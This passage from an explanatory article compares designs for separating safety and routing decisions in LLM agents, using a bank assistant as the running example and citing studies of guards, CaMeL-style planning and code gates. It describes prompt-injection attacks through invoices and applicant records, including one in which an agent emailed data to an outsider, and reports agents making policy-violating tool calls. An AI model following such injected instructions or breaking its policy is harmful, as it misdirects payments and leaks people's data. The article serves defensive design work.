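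In a test on 48 tasks with 16 tools per task, a small model completed six tasks when AgentWeave narrowed the tools it saw. It completed none when it saw all 16 tools, a random eight, or the eight whose descriptions best matched the request. AgentWeave also cut the text the model had to read by 62%. But in 46% of the tasks, it removed at least one of the tools that originally came with the task, so the model couldn't choose that tool.

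Singla and colleagues don't regard hiding tools as a security boundary, and argue that a separate check that fails closed must still authorize the chosen tool before it runs. This seems right, because a tool that suits a customer in general may be wrong for a particular request. The bank shouldn't hide the payment tool from a verified customer, but it should still check each payee. The experiment didn't include this check, so it provides no evidence about how well one works.

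The researchers also recommend recording what happens at each stage. If a payment doesn't go out, the bank could then tell whether its software hid the payment tool from the model, the model didn't call the tool, the authorization check blocked the call, or the tool broke.

A system with two stages can still be a coupled component. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a router whose first stage picks one of four actions: call one agent, plan a task for several agents, answer directly, or escalate because of a safety or permission problem. The second stage chooses the agent and fills in the details. All of the model's safety judgement is in the first stage, where "escalate" is one label on a list, like "refuse" in the bank's coupled component. The second stage does not review that judgement.

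AgentGate adds fixed safeguards in ordinary code. If a request contains sensitive words, the code escalates it regardless of the model's choice. But if the first stage fails and any agents are available, the code calls one, so the router fails open except on requests with those words. If the second stage doesn't name a valid agent, the code picks the one whose description shares the most words with the request. That is a reasonable guess for ordering food, one of the test tasks, but not for moving money.

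Of the five models that Cheng and colleagues tried, the best balanced chose the right action for 94% of 400 test requests and escalated every request that it should have. A smaller model from the same family escalated only 48% of the requests that it should have, even with the safeguards. A comparison system that used only fixed rules escalated none correctly. The safeguards therefore seem to have added little, and the safety of the design depended on the model.

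The study doesn't establish that two stages are better than one. AgentGate did far better than a model that made the whole choice in one call, but the researchers had trained AgentGate's model for the task and used the other without further training.

### Anthropic's advice on separate calls

For developers who want a model to make the safety decision, Anthropic recommends having one call screen the request while another answers it. It says this "tends to perform better than having the same LLM call handle both". Anthropic's guide draws on work with dozens of teams but gives no data for this claim. The claim is also about separating screening from writing an answer, a much longer task than choosing where to send a request, so the benefit for a router could be smaller.

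Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) repeats the advice, again without figures. It also tells developers to try a single call first and split the work only if that isn't good enough. A team can follow both recommendations only if it measures false passes, because a coupled component that routes well may seem good enough until someone tests it on requests it should stop.

Some indirect evidence supports a separate guard. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested agents in situations that tempted them to break a policy. Agents that hadn't seen the policy made forbidden tool calls in more than 98% of these cases. Putting the policy in the agent's own prompt cut violations sharply but left many. A separate guard trained for the task reduced the remaining violations by 44% in familiar kinds of work and 40% in unfamiliar ones, leaving a violation rate of about 8% in both.

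The guard had special training that the agent lacked, so separation alone may not explain the improvement. Other separate guards in the study did less well. One blocked few legitimate requests but missed more violations, and another blocked many legitimate requests but still wasn't the best at stopping violations.

The best arrangement may also depend on the model. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe tool calls 2.4% of the time when a guard checked only text, and 6.8% when a guard checked each action in advance. Across the models in the study, unsafe financial tool calls rose from 4.5% to 6.5% when a guard checked only text. The rise may be chance, since it's hard to see why an extra check would cause more unsafe payments. Either way, a bank can't assume that a text filter protects its payment tool.

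### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A second model gives limited protection if an attacker's text reaches both models. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to explain an invoice. The planning model receives only the request and writes a short program to open the file, summarize it, and show the summary. Another model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and writes the summary. Hidden instructions in the invoice might corrupt the summary, but they can't start a payment because the program contains no payment step.

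Paying the invoice is more dangerous because the program then includes a payment step and takes the account number from the file. An attacker can replace that number without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and code checks the labels before each tool runs (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The bank could forbid payments to any account number that came only from a document.

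Such checks can make many legitimate tasks impossible. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of 16 simulated banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The table shows how many runs each completed correctly when nobody was attacking.

| Design | GPT-5.2 (of 48) | MiMo-v2.5 (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label checks off | 32 | 34 |
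| CaMeL, label checks on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, label checks on | 36 | 31 |

With its label checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished, and with them off it still resisted about 99%. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the task would never include, so separating the plan from the untrusted text was usually enough. The label checks stopped only a handful more attacks and halved the number of completed tasks. But these standard attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and a determined attacker would target its weaknesses.

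Randori recovers the lost tasks in two ways. It first runs each program on invented data, so it can correct mistakes before it reads anything an attacker might have written. It also lets the planning model declare in advance that it will trust a particular value, such as the contents of a bill the customer wants to pay. Trusting the bill in advance means that a false one can do harm again. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs failed, and in both the customer had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. Checking bills against a list of known payees might catch false ones, which labels can't detect.

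#### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other, as a router does when it hands a request to a lane. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinating agent's planning model never saw that text, but its program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also sent the email.

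All three agents used CaMeL, and none broke its rules. The bank would have the same problem if its router put text from an invoice into the instructions for the payments lane. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues give each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and have code reject any instruction that includes a tool's output.

Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two channels. Most of the improvement was in older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. The researchers warn that these results don't show immunity, because attackers in a large public competition got past every leading model they faced.

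In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models. The researchers had turned off the label checks, so these drops came from separating the plan from the data.

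Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before it saw any results. For example, when a customer asks the bank to "find out why I'm overdrawn and fix it," the right action depends on what the account shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026) found the same limit in agents that operate a computer screen, although advance planning worked for more tasks than they had expected.

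*APPA* (2026) describes a system that can continue a task after a data rule blocks a tool call. The system completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

### Time, context and rules that code can't express

The delay from a separate gate depends mostly on the kind of model it uses. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives typical times of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for large guard models and 0.035 to 0.05 seconds for small classifiers. RouteBR's main model took about 1.4 seconds per request, so a large guard in front of it would add 15% to 44% to the wait, and a small classifier would add 3% to 4%. Guards that work as agents, following a checklist over several steps, are slower still. In *ToolSafe*'s (2026) tests, one took about eight times as long per check as an ordinary guard model.

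The bank can avoid most of this delay by running the gate and the router at the same time and starting the lane only when both have finished. This is safer than running the gate alongside an agent that can already use tools, because choosing a lane doesn't change anything by itself.

Running both calls at the same time doesn't reduce the amount of text the bank pays for. Suppose the conversation is 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the safety and routing instructions are 500 tokens each. A single call processes 4,000 tokens, while two calls process 7,000 in total, or 75% more. A small guard model costs less per token, which reduces the extra cost. The developers of GOV.UK Chat merged their output checks into one call partly to avoid this kind of expense.

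Two components can also return contradictory results. The bank's gate might allow a message that its router flags as suspected fraud and sends to a member of staff. Anthropic advises developers to decide how to combine results before building parallel calls, and to avoid parallel calls if they have no plan for contradictions. The simplest plan for a bank is to stop whenever either component flags a message, but then a false alarm from either one blocks a legitimate message.

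A separate gate may lack context that the router has. If a customer writes "Yes, go ahead", a gate that reads only the latest message can't tell whether the customer is agreeing to a £20 bill or a £4,000 transfer. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a separate checker that bases its verdict on the conversation and, when it blocks an action, tells the agent how to correct it. Giving the gate the whole conversation supplies the missing context, but also gives an attacker more ways to influence the gate. Enforcement code can avoid both problems by reading the payee and the amount from the proposed payment.

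*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes that code gates help only when the system's records show whether an action breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise carry out the action, and forbidden actions actually come up. For example, a gate against unknown payees adds nothing if a bank's tool already rejects them. When all three conditions hold, a gate can even increase the number of tasks completed, because a forbidden change to the records often spoils the rest of the task without producing an error.

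The rule "Don't let a frightened customer send money to a scammer" fails the first condition, because no record shows that a customer is frightened. Even precise rules leave such gaps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes an agent's policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and blocks every tool call that the policy forbids. It still needed a language model to judge whether agents had broken requirements that weren't expressed in Lean.

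### What each kind of separation gives the bank

The bank could separate the two decisions in five ways, and it could combine several of them.

| What the bank separates | What it gains | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs: one call returns the permission and the lane in two fields | The log can show a payment request that must not proceed | One misreading makes both fields wrong | A few more words of output |
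| Calls: one model answers two prompts | Staff can edit the routing prompt without changing the safety prompt | The same weakness or trick affects both answers | A second reading of the conversation |
| Models: a guard model and a different router | The guard catches some requests that the router misreads | Both models read the same misleading message | Another model to run, test and update |
| Inputs: the planning model never reads the invoice | Hidden text can't add a payment to the plan | The invoice supplies a false account number | Failed tasks when the next step depends on a document |
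| Final authority: code checks the bank's records before a payment | No wording can get round a rule | No rule covers the danger, or a misroute avoids the right rule | Writing and maintaining the rules |

Separating the two decisions further doesn't always require more model calls. Letting code make the final decision protects against more kinds of model error than adding a second model call, and RouteBR does this with only one call.

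The best design depends on the danger. If a customer who hasn't passed the identity check asks to send £4,000, code with final authority can block the payment every time, provided it covers every route to the payment tool. Splitting the two decisions across separate outputs, calls or models still leaves the safety decision to a model that might get it wrong.

Separate outputs give almost no protection against the invoice with hidden instructions, because a model that obeys those instructions can write "may proceed: yes" as easily as "lane: payments". Separate calls or models help only if the hidden text fails to mislead one of them. Separate inputs keep the text away from the safety decision, and a code check on the payee catches an invoice that changes the account number.

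The scam victim is the hardest case. Neither separate inputs nor the identity check helps, because the real customer typed the request. The pause on large transfers to new payees would catch many such payments, but it would also delay legitimate first payments to a builder or a solicitor. A model that reads the conversation could recognize the story about a caller and a "safe account", though it would miss some versions.

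The bank could use both the model and the code by letting the model make the code stricter but never more lenient. If the model detects signs of a scam, the code pauses the payment even when no other rule applies. The ordinary rules still apply when the model detects nothing, so a scammer who coaches the customer to sound calm avoids only the extra pause.
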